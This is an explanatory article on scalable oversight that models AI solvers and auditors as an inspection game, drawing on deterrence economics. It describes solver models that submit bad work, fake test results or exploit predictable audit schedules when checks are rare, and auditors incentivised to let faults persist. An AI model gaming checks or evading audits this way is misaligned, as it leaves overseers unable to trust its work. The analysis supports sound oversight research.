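# Training AI agents and their auditors with rewards that depend on audit results

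## The agent, the auditor and the rewards that link them

Developers train many AI agents by scoring their work and adjusting the agents to score higher. When properly checking every piece of work costs too much, a developer can have a second model, the auditor, read the work and send only the doubtful pieces to be checked. The developer then rewards or penalises the agent according to the result, and can train the auditor on the same results. Each model's training then depends on the other's behaviour, because careful work leaves fewer faults to find and rare checks make careless work more rewarding. The approach belongs to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people cannot examine in full, and much of its theory comes from the economics of law enforcement.

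Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a small agent-auditor pair at Princeton University. The agent, a language model, receives a programming problem and either writes a Python program or declines. The auditor, a second model, reads the problem and the program. It either lets the program pass or writes an assertion, a single line of test code that should hold for any correct program and fail for this one if it has a bug. A sandbox runs the program against the benchmark's own tests and against the assertion. Both models receive rewards that depend on the combined result. After training, the agent submitted far fewer wrong programs, partly because it declined more often.

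The *principal* is the person or organisation that sets the rewards and whose aims the training should serve. The *solver* is the model that does the work, and the *auditor* is the model or person that decides whether to challenge that work. An *audit* subjects a piece of work to a check that takes more resources than accepting it, and the result of the check is the *verdict*. Programming is an easy case because running tests takes few resources and the verdict is usually right. For an essay or a research plan, the check might be a review by a human expert or a debate between two models in front of a judge, and the verdict can be wrong.

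### Five outcomes and five rewards

Each round ends in one of five ways. The solver may do good work that goes unchallenged, or good work that the auditor challenges (a *false positive*). It may do bad work that the auditor catches, or bad work that no audit catches (a *silent failure*). It may also abstain, which leaves nothing to audit. The auditor can abstain too, by declining to challenge. If the reward depended only on whether the work was good, it would be the same for a caught bug and a missed one, and the auditor would have nothing to learn from.

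The list of payments and penalties for these outcomes is the *reward vector*, and one particular setting of it is a *reward profile*. The simplest version in Agarwal and colleagues has five entries:

- r_A is the solver's reward when an audit passes its work, or when no audit happens.
- r_M is the solver's reward when an audit finds its work bad. It is lower than r_A and usually negative. The difference, r_A − r_M, is the *penalty gap*.
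- r_catch is the auditor's reward for a challenge that exposes bad work.
- r_fp is what the auditor pays for challenging good work.
- r_audit is what the auditor pays for any audit, whatever the verdict.

The solver's payoff also depends on *temptation*, written Ω, which is whatever the solver gains from misbehaving, apart from any audit. The principal does not set Ω. The table below shows the payoffs, assuming for now that verdicts are always right. Its last column gives the principal's own values in a toy version of the game, which Agarwal and colleagues ran with two very small neural networks before they moved to language models.

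| Outcome | Solver gets | Auditor gets | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, unchallenged | r_A | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bad work, caught | r_M + Ω | r_catch − r_audit | 0.5 |
| Good work, challenged | r_A | −r_fp − r_audit | −0.3 |
| Bad work, missed | r_A + Ω | 0 | −1.0 |
| Solver abstains | no entry in the simplest version | 0 | 0.1 |

Most of the difficulty comes from the first and fourth rows. To the principal they are the best and worst outcomes, two points apart. The auditor gets nothing in either, and the solver does better in the bad one. Without an audit, the principal does not know which of the two has happened, so it cannot reward them differently.

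The coding experiment did not have that limit, because the sandbox ran the reference tests on every program. Its default reward profile could therefore give the solver 1.0 for a correct program and only 0.1 for a bug that the auditor missed. The solver also lost 1.0 for a caught bug and received 0.1 for abstaining, while the auditor received 1.0 for a catch and lost 1.0 for a false positive. Few principals outside programming could offer the first two of those rewards, since they would have to know whether unaudited work was correct.

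### Why the rewards differ from the principal's values

Agarwal and colleagues train the models on rewards that differ from what the principal wants, because they treat rewards purely as a tool for steering behaviour. They judge a reward profile by the principal's values once both models have adapted to it. The principal's average score for the resulting behaviour is the *principal value*.

The principal values caught bad work at 0.5 because the auditor did its job, but using that value as the solver's reward could encourage bad work. A solver that knows its program is wrong could then abstain and receive 0.1, or submit the program and receive 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1.0 if not. Submitting would have the higher expected reward once the auditor catches more than about 73% of bad programs, so a vigilant auditor would encourage the solver to submit programs it knows are wrong. The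 default profile avoids this by rewarding the auditor and penalizing the solver when bad work is caught.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the table as favouring abstention over a wrong attempt, but by the same calculation that holds only while the auditor misses more than about a quarter of the bad work. They ask readers to treat the values more as a ranking than as magnitudes. That is fair for a toy example, but the training procedure averages the values, so their sizes affect which profile looks best.

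### What an incentive is for a trained model

Reinforcement learning samples outputs from a model, scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that higher-scoring outputs become more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The model's *policy* is the set of probabilities of its possible outputs in a given situation. The coding experiment used a common variant called Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produced eight answers, and the training compared each answer's reward with those of the other seven. Over thousands of prompts, small parameter changes can add up to a substantial change in a model's behavior.

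The procedure does not require the model to know that rewards exist, so Agarwal and colleagues define incentives by their effect. An agent has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally increases the probability of that behaviour. This definition also covers a model that does reason about its rewards. Words such as "gains", "pays" and "temptation" are shorthand for whether training makes a behaviour more or less likely.

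Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour a principal wants and works back to rules and payments that would produce it. Here the payments are the reward vector, and the participants are the agent and the auditor, whose policies are still changing.

### Becker's offender

The economic model behind this arrangement dates from 1968, when Gary Becker first published *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which treats crime as a problem for ordinary economic analysis. In his model, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment, and offends if the gain is larger. Enforcement also costs money, so there is an amount of crime that minimises society's total loss, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. The state reaches that amount by choosing the punishment and the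 probability of conviction together.

In the notation above, the solver's side of the calculation is short. Misbehaving brings in Ω. If audits happen with probability p, it costs p × (r_A − r_M) on average. Misbehaviour pays when

Ω > p × (r_A − r_M).

If the temptation is 0.5 and the penalty gap is 2, the solver profits from bad work as long as audits reach fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Doubling the gap lowers this threshold to one in eight. This is Becker's approach to deterrence, in which the state saves money on police by raising fines.

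In one respect, a trained model fits the role of Becker's rational offender rather well. It does not have to be rational or calculate expected rewards itself, because training does something close to that calculation. Over many samples, it averages the rewards for caught and uncaught bad work, and the policy drifts towards whichever behaviour has the higher average.

There are several places where I would expect the likeness to break down, though.

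The comparison with law enforcement is weaker when punishment is rare. A fine that nobody has ever paid can still deter someone who has read the statute, but training responds only to what occurs in its samples. At an audit rate of 1%, a group of eight bad answers has about a 92% chance of receiving no audits. A huge penalty does not make up for this under GRPO, because the standard method divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth is penalized, the update is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Combining rare audits with large penalties may therefore work poorly in this kind of training, even where the inequality implies that it should work.

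Becker's offender also knows that he is committing an offence, whereas a solver may submit a wrong program because it cannot tell that the program is wrong. No penalty deters an error that the solver cannot recognise. At most, the solver learns from the penalty to abstain on the kinds of problem where it often fails. Agarwal and colleagues allow for some of this in an extension of their model, where the solver has a probability below one half of doing the opposite of what it chose, whether it chose to behave well or badly.

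The largest difference is that Becker's state chooses the chance of detection, while here it depends on the policy of an auditor that is also learning. When the solver rarely errs, the auditor finds few errors and each audit still lowers its reward, so training pushes it to audit less. The p in the inequality therefore changes in response to the penalty, and game theory gives a formula for the pair of probabilities at which the two pressures balance.

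### Where temptation comes from

Agarwal and colleagues assume temptation rather than measure it. They expect it because ordinary training can unintentionally favour bad behaviour. For example, they say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people tend to approve of, pushes models to give plausible wrong answers when they should abstain.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this confident guessing. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn this way. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains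 no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but they argue that developers discourage this by scoring models on accuracy.

Most benchmarks give credit only for correct answers. A guess with probability q of being right earns q on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small q is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might earn points but a blank answer can't. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

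Their figures for two OpenAI models show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini. If each error loses a point, however, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot establish that accuracy scoring caused o4-mini's guessing.

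In a further test, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, and it almost entirely stopped declining questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, which means that fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. The model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and an instruction about scoring was enough to make it answer them.

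The classic remedy is to penalize errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns 0, guessing has a positive expected reward only when q, the probability of being correct, exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

A solver under audit faces the same calculation, except that it is penalized for an error only if the auditor catches it. Under the default profile of the coding experiment, a solver whose auditor catches every bug should attempt a problem only when its chance of success is above 55%. That threshold falls to about 38% if the auditor catches half the bugs. If the auditor catches none, the solver should attempt any problem it has some chance of solving. This is the same incentive an accuracy benchmark creates, even though the solver's reward settings haven't changed.

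## Theory: what each reward does when both sides choose freely

How often the auditor catches bad work depends on its own rewards as well as the solver's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game in which the solver chooses how often to behave well and the auditor chooses how often to audit. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, and neither can commit to a choice in advance. Such *inspection games* go back at least to 1962, when Melvin Dresher used one to study arms-control inspections, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim the resulting formula as new.

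### What each side gains by changing its behaviour

Write p_align for the probability that the solver behaves well and p_audit for the probability that the auditor audits, and suppose for now that verdicts are always right. Rearranging Becker's inequality gives the advantage of good work over bad, which is the solver's margin:

solver's margin = p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

If the margin is positive, good work scores higher on average and training makes it more frequent.

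The auditor earns nothing when it declines to challenge, so its margin is the average payoff from an audit. The work is bad with probability 1 − p_align, which gives

auditor's margin = (1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit.

The auditor's margin depends on how much bad work there is and on the auditor's own three rewards. It does not include the solver's penalty, so the auditor has the same incentive whether a caught solver loses 1 point or 100.

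Agarwal and colleagues give no numerical example for this game, so the figures below are calculated from their formulas. The running example uses r_A = 1, r_M = −1, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and Ω = 0.5. Each cell shows the solver's payoff, then the auditor's.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor declines |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves well | 1, −1.1 | 1, 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | −0.5, 0.9 | 1.5, 0 |

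### Why neither side settles on one action

This table has no *pure equilibrium*, a cell that neither side could improve on by changing only its own action. If the solver behaves well and the auditor audits, the auditor loses 1.1 and does better to stop. Once it stops, the solver can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by misbehaving. Auditing is then worth 0.9, so the auditor starts again. This lowers the solver's payoff to −0.5, so the solver does better to behave well, which restarts the cycle.

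The same cycle exists whenever the temptation is above zero but smaller than the penalty gap, a catch adds more to the auditor's reward than an audit subtracts, and auditing good work lowers the auditor's reward (r_audit + r_fp above zero).

If one condition fails, both sides can settle into fixed behavior. If there is no temptation, the solver behaves well and no audits are needed. If an audit lowers the auditor's reward by more than a catch raises it, the auditor never audits and the solver always misbehaves. If the temptation exceeds the penalty gap, the solver misbehaves even when it is always audited. A principal could also reward the auditor enough to offset what it loses by auditing good work. The auditor would then audit everything and the solver would always behave well, but the principal would have to check every piece of work, which the auditor was meant to make unnecessary.

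### The mixed equilibrium

When no cell is stable, the game still has a *mixed equilibrium*, a pair of probabilities at which neither side gains by changing its own. A side will only mix two actions if both pay the same, so both margins must be zero. Setting them to zero gives

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

In the running example, the solver behaves well 45% of the time and the auditor audits 25% of the time. With the rewards in the table, a 25% audit rate means bad work earns 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, the same as good work. When 55% of the work is bad, an audit earns 0.55 × 0.9 − 0.45 × 1.1 = 0, the same as declining to audit.

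In these formulas, the solver's behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's rewards and temptation. This is because each side must be indifferent between its options. The solver's good behaviour must be at the level where auditing just breaks even, and the solver's own penalty doesn't affect that level.

In theory, this gives the principal a great deal of control. Agarwal and colleagues point out that suitable rewards can place the equilibrium at any pair of probabilities, such as 99% good work and 1% audits. They add that the two sides generally do not move toward this equilibrium, and that a model's parameters may not be able to produce it. The formulas do not determine whether learning models reach it, because that depends on training dynamics.

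### Changing one reward at a time

The next table changes the running example one or two entries at a time. Its last column uses the principal's values from the toy version of the game.

| Change to the running example | Good work | Audit rate | Silent failures | Principal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% | 41% | −0.04 |
| Penalty gap of 4 instead of 2 | 45% | 12.5% | 48% | −0.07 |
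| r_audit of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 35% | 25% | 49% | −0.17 |
| r_fp of 0 instead of 1 | 90% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.55 |
| r_catch of 10 instead of 1 | 90% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.55 |
| r_fp of 0 and penalty gap of 4 | 90% | 12.5% | 9% | 0.67 |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the audits but does not change the solver's behaviour. Because less of the bad work is now audited, silent failures rise and the principal ends up slightly worse off.

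A larger penalty can still be useful once good work is common, because it reduces the number of audits. With the toy values, an audit of bad work gains the principal 1.5 and an audit of good work loses it 1.3, so audits are worth having only while less than about 54% of the work is good. Reducing audits therefore lowers the principal's value when 45% of the work is good, but when 90% is good, halving them raises that value from 0.55 to 0.67. A principal with these values should fix the auditor's rewards first and then use the solver's penalty to reduce audits.

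Raising the temptation Ω has the opposite effect to raising the penalty gap. If Ω doubles to 1, the audit rate doubles to 50% and the solver behaves no worse. A principal that tracked only the solver's error rate would not notice that the solver had become more inclined to misbehave, but could see it from the rise in audits.

The auditor's three rewards are easier to follow through the *shortfall*, the share of work that is bad at equilibrium:

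1 − p_align = (r_audit + r_fp) / (r_catch + r_fp).

This is the success rate at which auditing breaks even. In the running example, the auditor must find a fault in 55% of its audits to offset its penalties, so up to 55% of the solver's work can be bad before auditing increases the auditor's reward. A larger penalty per audit, r_audit, raises the break-even rate. At r_audit = 0.3 it is 65%, and only 35% of the work is good. Removing this penalty would lower the share of bad work only to 50%, because the auditor would still be penalized for false positives.

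Raising the catch reward lowers the shortfall, but with diminishing returns. With a false-positive penalty (r_fp) of 1, reaching 90% good work requires a catch reward of 10, and reaching 99% requires 109. Without the penalty, a catch reward of 10 is enough for 99%. Only the ratios between the auditor's three rewards matter, so doubling all three has no effect.

From these results, r_fp looks like a reward that a principal should remove, partly because of what counts as a false positive in such a simple model. The auditor chooses how often to audit without seeing the work, so every audit of good work counts as a false positive, and r_fp acts as an extra penalty for auditing. An auditor incurs it whenever it audits good work, even if it never makes a careless accusation.

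The auditor in the coding experiment reads the program before deciding whether to challenge it. For such an auditor, the charge also penalizes guesses more than careful challenges. The more reliably the auditor can tell good programs from bad ones, the less often it incurs r_fp and the less the charge discourages it from auditing. The 90% figure therefore does not predict what removing the charge would do in that experiment.

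### The paradox of penalties

The claim that a heavier penalty leaves behaviour unchanged is hard to accept, and political scientists argued about it for several years. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compared two decisions that look alike: whether to go out without an umbrella when it might rain, and whether to speed when the police might be on the road. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting a patrol depends on what people decide, because the police would rather enforce the law when people speed and save the effort when they don't. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the police like the weather, after the castaway who planned as though he were alone until he found a footprint. He considered Becker's theory of deterrence an example of this mistake.

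His game between police and public has the same structure as the audit game, and substituting the audit rewards into his solution gives the two formulas above. He proved that a higher penalty lowers the frequency of enforcement at equilibrium but doesn't change the frequency of violations. He showed that rewarding people who obey the law has the same effect. In the audit game, either raising r_A from 1 to 3 or lowering r_M from −1 to −3 widens the penalty gap to 4 and halves the frequency of audits.

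In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) argued that heavier penalties reduce violations only in the short run. When fines rise, drivers slow down. The police then find fewer speeders and patrol less, so drivers speed up again until violations return to their old level. Tsebelis used the argument against both of the usual remedies for crime, heavier penalties and better social conditions, and recommended changing the monitor's payoffs instead. In the audit game, those payoffs are r_catch, r_fp and r_audit. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which rewarding inspectors changes violation rates in unexpected directions.

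Tsebelis offered indirect evidence for his theorem. A 1978 review of crime statistics by Nagin had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, which Tsebelis took as consistent with the theorem. The finding is equally consistent with a modest deterrent effect that the statistics were too poor to reveal. Laboratory versions of the game are a better test because an experimenter can change the penalty and nothing else.

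#### How the auditor's pay can break the result

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) had already modelled the tax authority as a player in a game of this kind. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, they objected that economists following Becker took the behaviour of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as given. In their model, the taxpayer files a return and the IRS then decides whether to audit it. They ruled out audit policies announced in advance, which they called "empty threats", because the IRS would have reason to abandon such a policy once taxpayers had filed.

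They also assumed that the IRS tries to maximise revenue, including penalties, after paying for its audits. If the auditor keeps what the offender pays, a larger penalty also raises r_catch, and the paradox no longer holds. If r_catch in the running example is always half the penalty gap, doubling the gap to 4 still halves the audits, but it also raises r_catch to 2, which lifts good work from 45% to 63%. The theorem applies only when the solver's penalty and the auditor's reward are set independently, and a developer who sets both can tie them together.

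Graetz and colleagues included some taxpayers who comply out of habit, whatever the odds of an audit. A similar assumption in the audit game can lead the auditor to stop auditing altogether, a weakness that the single equilibrium doesn't show. Suppose the solver has nothing to gain from misbehaving on 60% of tasks, and the auditor can't tell these tasks from the others. Then at most 40% of the work can be bad. The auditor needs 55% to break even, so it stops auditing, and the solver misbehaves on every task where it gains from doing so. Raising the solver's penalty doesn't change this. The auditor's rewards have to make auditing worthwhile at the rate of bad work that the principal wants to catch, which could be far below half.

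#### Objections to the one-shot game

*Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) is a debate published as a single article. William Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game because the police and the public meet repeatedly. Peter Ordeshook objected to reducing the situation to two players and said the analysis contained technical errors. Tsebelis defended the analysis.

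Repetition matters for people because they can behave well now to avoid closer scrutiny later. The solver in the coding experiment had little reason to do this. Training scored each program only on its own round, so a program gained nothing by making later audits less likely. Bianco's objection would be stronger for an agent whose reward covers a long task with many audits, since good conduct early in the task could then lead to laxer checking later.

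Tsebelis argued in 1989 that the public need not act as a single player. If each driver compares the recent results of speeding and obeying, and the police do the same with their own options, the probabilities at which nobody has a reason to change are the same as if the public were one player. Training treats a solver's samples in a similar way, since each faces an audit rate it cannot influence. But the argument only identifies an equilibrium and does not prove that the players will reach it.

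Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reported the same result for two further models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs for certain and one in which each side has several strategies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, concluded that the result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how the players are linked. One example of such a link is the one between fines and the auditor's pay.

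#### What a penalty can still change

Even in the simple game, raising the penalty gap increases good work if it lifts the gap above the temptation, because below that level the solver always misbehaves. In the running example, a gap of 0.4 produces no good work, while a gap of 0.6 produces 45% good work, with audits at 83%. Raising the gap further only reduces the audits. Tsebelis made the same distinction for economic sanctions between countries, where a penalty smaller than the gain from the offence does not deter it.

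A penalty can also change the kind of misbehaviour. Under Tsebelis's more general theorem, which covers games with many actions, changing a player's payoffs may change which actions that player mixes. Suppose the solver can either fake its test results, with a temptation of 0.5, or leave the code untidy, with a temptation of 0.2, and each has a penalty gap of 2. Equilibrium audits run at 25%. Untidy code isn't worthwhile for the solver at that rate, so all the bad work is faked results. If the principal raises the gap for faking to 10, audits fall to 10% and the solver switches entirely to untidy code. The share of bad work is still 55%, as long as the auditor gets the same reward for catching either. The principal would probably still prefer untidy code to faked results, which is a reason to grade penalties by harm. This reason doesn't appear in the two-action game.

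### When verdicts are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues also allow the check to return the wrong verdict in the extension where the solver sometimes does the opposite of what it chose. The check labels truly bad work as bad at a *true-positive rate* and truly good work as bad at a *false-positive rate*, and they assume only that the true-positive rate is higher. This false-positive rate measures the check's mistakes, whereas a false positive in the reward vector means that the auditor challenged good work.

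Take a solver error of 5%, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The figures that follow are again calculations from the formulas. If the solver chooses to behave well, an audit condemns its work with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%. If it chooses to misbehave, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Choosing well therefore reduces the risk of a bad verdict by 72 percentage points, where an errorless check would reduce it by 100. The solver's margin shrinks to match:

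solver's margin = p_audit × 0.72 × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

With a penalty gap of 2 and a temptation of 0.5, the audit rate needed to offset the temptation rises from 25% to 0.5 / 1.44, or about 35%. Widening the penalty gap to about 2.8 would bring the rate back down to 25%, so the principal can make up for an unreliable check with a heavier penalty. However, some solvers whose work was good would also receive that heavier penalty.

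The change on the auditor's side is more troublesome. Nobody in the game knows whether the work was truly good, so the auditor's reward has to depend on the verdict. Any guilty verdict adds r_catch to its reward, even if the work was good, and any clearing verdict subtracts r_fp, even if the work was bad. The auditor still breaks even at 55%, but this is now the share of audits that end in a guilty verdict. In the running example, that happens when the solver chooses well 43.1% of the time, which makes 43.75% of its work truly good, a small drop from 45%.

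The trouble starts when the principal raises the catch reward to get more good work. With perfect verdicts, a higher catch reward pushes good work towards 100% without ever reaching it, because an auditor facing only good work would never catch anything. With errors, the auditor wins 14% of its challenges even against a solver that always tries to behave well. Challenging such a solver pays if

0.14 × r_catch > 0.86 × r_fp + r_audit.

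With r_fp at 1 and r_audit at 0.1, the mixed equilibrium disappears once the catch reward exceeds about 6.9. The auditor then challenges everything, and the solver always chooses to behave well. Agarwal and colleagues describe this outcome as undesirable because audits can be expensive. Most verdicts against the work are also wrong. Of every 1,000 pieces of work, 140 fail the check, and 95 of those are good.

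A catch reward of 10 therefore leads the auditor to audit everything when the check errs one time in ten, whereas with perfect verdicts it gave 90% good work with 25% audits. Removing the false-positive charge (r_fp = 0) while keeping the catch reward at 1 also leads the auditor to challenge everything, because challenging a well-behaved solver earns 0.14 on average, more than the 0.1 deducted for each challenge. A false-positive charge of 0.05 would be enough to stop the auditor from profiting from the check's mistakes in this way, so the charge is useful even though it first appeared only to hinder good behaviour.

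Just below the threshold, with r_fp at 1 and a catch reward of 6, the solver chooses to behave well almost 98% of the time, and the audit rate stays at 35%. A principal could aim for that point, but would need to know the check's error rates rather precisely. If the false-positive rate were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the threshold would drop from 6.9 to about 4.9, and the same catch reward of 6 would make the auditor challenge everything. For expert reviews and debates, where few principals could measure a false-positive rate to within five percentage points, a lower catch reward is safer, though it leads to more bad work.

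The model also treats the error rates as constants, though a check is likely to find gross faults more easily than subtle ones. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a simultaneous audit game without that assumption. The game concerns machine unlearning, in which an operator chooses how thoroughly to remove a person's data from a trained model. Less thorough removal preserves more of the model's accuracy but is easier for the auditor's statistical tests to detect. As deletion requests increase, thorough removal reduces accuracy more, so the operator removes data less thoroughly. Yet the auditor's best response can be to inspect less, because the violations have become easier to find. By the same reasoning, a solver under audit would be most tempted to commit small faults, which an audit is least likely to expose.

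## Theory: audit rules fixed in advance

In the inspection game, the auditor audits only as often as its own rewards make worthwhile. A principal can instead fix the audit rate in advance and keep to it even when audits find nothing, which economists call *commitment*. Commitment stops the cycle between the two sides because only the solver can still adjust.

In the running example, the temptation is 0.5 and the penalty gap is 2, so good work scores higher than bad at any audit rate above 25%. An auditor free to choose its own rate also ended up at 25%, but the solver did good work only 45% of the time. If the principal commits to 26%, the solver does good work every time, and the number of audits is almost the same. The table uses the principal's values from the toy game and gives the limit as the fixed rate approaches the threshold from above.

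| Penalty gap | Who sets the audit rate | Good work | Audit rate | Principal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Auditor, freely | 45% | 25% | −0.04 |
| 2 | Principal, in advance | 100% | just over 25% | 0.67 |
| 10 | Auditor, freely | 45% | 5% | −0.09 |
| 10 | Principal, in advance | 100% | just over 5% | 0.93 |

When the audit rule is fixed in advance, the auditor can follow Becker's advice to raise the penalty and audit less, without making the solver behave worse. The paradox of penalties does not arise because the audit rate no longer responds to the solver's behavior.

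Fixing the audit rate in advance also helps when verdicts can be wrong. With the error rates used earlier, deterring the solver requires auditing about 35% of its work. Of every 1,000 pieces of work, the check then wrongly fails about 33 good ones, compared with 95 when a high catch reward led the auditor to challenge everything. Raising the penalty gap to 10 reduces the number wrongly failed to about 7, but each is penalized five times as much, so the total penalty on good work stays the same.

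### When a developer can commit

A training pipeline can often commit to an audit rate with a line of code. To audit 26% of submissions, the code draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each one and sends the work to be checked if the number is below 0.26. An announced rate doesn't have to be credible to the solver, because training exposes it to the actual rate.

Under GRPO, a larger penalty may lower the required audit rate by less than the inequality implies, because GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. I calculated the effect for a group of four good and four bad answers, using the running example's rewards and an independent audit draw for each answer. The average update favours good work only when the audit rate exceeds about 35% with a penalty gap of 2, or about 26% with a gap of 10, whereas the inequality gives 25% and 5%. A developer using GRPO should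 therefore test a low audit rate before relying on it.

Some audit rules are hard to fix in advance. If a trained auditor decides what to challenge, the audit rate changes as its policy changes. If human experts do the audits, a manager who sees months of clean results has good reason to assign them elsewhere. Graetz and colleagues saw the same problem in tax audits. Code can set how often an expert receives work to review, but not how carefully the expert reads it.

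Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied the best contract for a principal that cannot commit to an audit rule in advance. Such a contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. In an earlier version of the problem, in Khalil (1991), *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, the principal sees the output and then audits the agent's production costs at a rate that is its best response to the agent's probability of misreporting. Khalil (1997) found that the principal audits more often than it would with commitment and has to trade efficient production against noncompliance. In the simpler audit game, the audit rate stays at about 25% without commitment, and the whole loss comes from worse behaviour.

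Lending has the same problem. In *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, a lender cannot promise to audit the borrower's profits, and the borrower's best plan is to misreport them with some probability. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, found a partial remedy in which the agent reports to a mediator, who randomly picks a contract. The principal sees the contract but not the report, which limits what the principal learns before deciding whether to audit.

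#### An auditor that commits for its own benefit

The effect of a fixed rule also depends on whose interests it serves. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) analyses an inspection game in which the inspector can move first (as a Stackelberg leader) and the public responds. Giving this inspector a stronger incentive to enforce the law increases the number of offences. This result depends on the inspector moving first. When both sides choose at once, as in the earlier audit game, a higher reward for catches increases good work.

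The running example can reproduce the effect if the auditor also loses 1 point for every bad piece it misses. Suppose the auditor chooses an audit rate and must keep to it. Just above 25%, all the work is good and the auditor loses about 0.28 per piece on audits that find nothing. Just below 25%, all the work is bad and the auditor loses an average of about 0.53 per piece, counting both catches and misses. The auditor therefore prefers to deter bad work. If the catch reward rises from 1 to 3, however, the loss just below 25% shrinks to about 0.03, so the auditor does better by setting the rate there and collecting rewards for catching bad work that it could have prevented.

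An auditor rewarded for catching bad work has an incentive to let some of it continue, so a principal that wants deterrence should set the audit rate itself.

### Which reports to audit

So far, every piece of work has faced the same chance of an audit. In practice, a principal usually sees a statement first, such as a tax return or a solver's claim that its program passes all the tests, and can audit some statements more often than others.

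The economic theory of this choice began with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). *Costly state verification* means that one party knows a fact and the other must pay for a check to learn it. In one reading of Townsend's model, a firm knows the return on its project and an investor doesn't. If the payment varied among unchecked reports, the firm would always choose the report with the smallest payment, so the payment must be the same whenever nobody checks. The firm can pay less only by submitting to verification. The best contract of this kind resembles ordinary debt, in which the firm repays a fixed sum and the investor sees the accounts only when the return is so low that the firm defaults.

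Townsend's investor verifies low returns because a dishonest firm would want to report them. Tax authorities have the same reason to examine low reported incomes more closely. A solver is usually tempted to claim success, so the auditor has more reason to check those claims than an abstention that earns almost nothing, which hardly needs checking.

That contract requires verification of every report below the cut-off. Townsend also showed that checking at random can leave both parties better off, which he called a major criticism of the deterministic scheme. Auditing with certainty often makes the expected penalty much larger than deterrence requires. In the running example, auditing every piece would make the expected penalty four times the temptation and take four times as many audits as a 25% draw. The draw also has to be unpredictable. If the principal audited every fourth piece in order,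 a solver that kept count could misbehave on the other three without being audited.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied random audits by a principal collecting payments from someone whose wealth it cannot see. They found that the probability of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, added an agent who dislikes risk. The best policies in their model also use random audits and reward people whom an audit finds honest. Similarly, giving a solver a bonus for passing an audit would widen the penalty gap without making the penalty for failure harsher.

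These policies depend on a limit to punishment. Without one, the principal could keep raising the penalty and cut audits almost to nothing. Real penalties have limits, such as what the offender owns or what the law allows. Virginia, for example, charges a driver who evades a toll the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, a detection rate of just under 5% is enough to deter someone from dodging a $5 toll.

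### An audit rate for every report

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how a principal should set audit rates for a large population. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit whose requirements include having less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each applicant has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. Higher reports bring higher payments. The principal publishes an *audit vector*, a list with one audit probability for each possible report, and an audit always reveals whether the report was true. The penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment it brings, so nobody lies when an audit is certain.

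The expected value of a false report is its payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. This value doesn't depend on who is lying, so all liars prefer the same reports. Das and colleagues prove that the value of the best available lie is then a threshold. Anyone whose honest payment is above it tells the truth, and anyone below it tells that lie.

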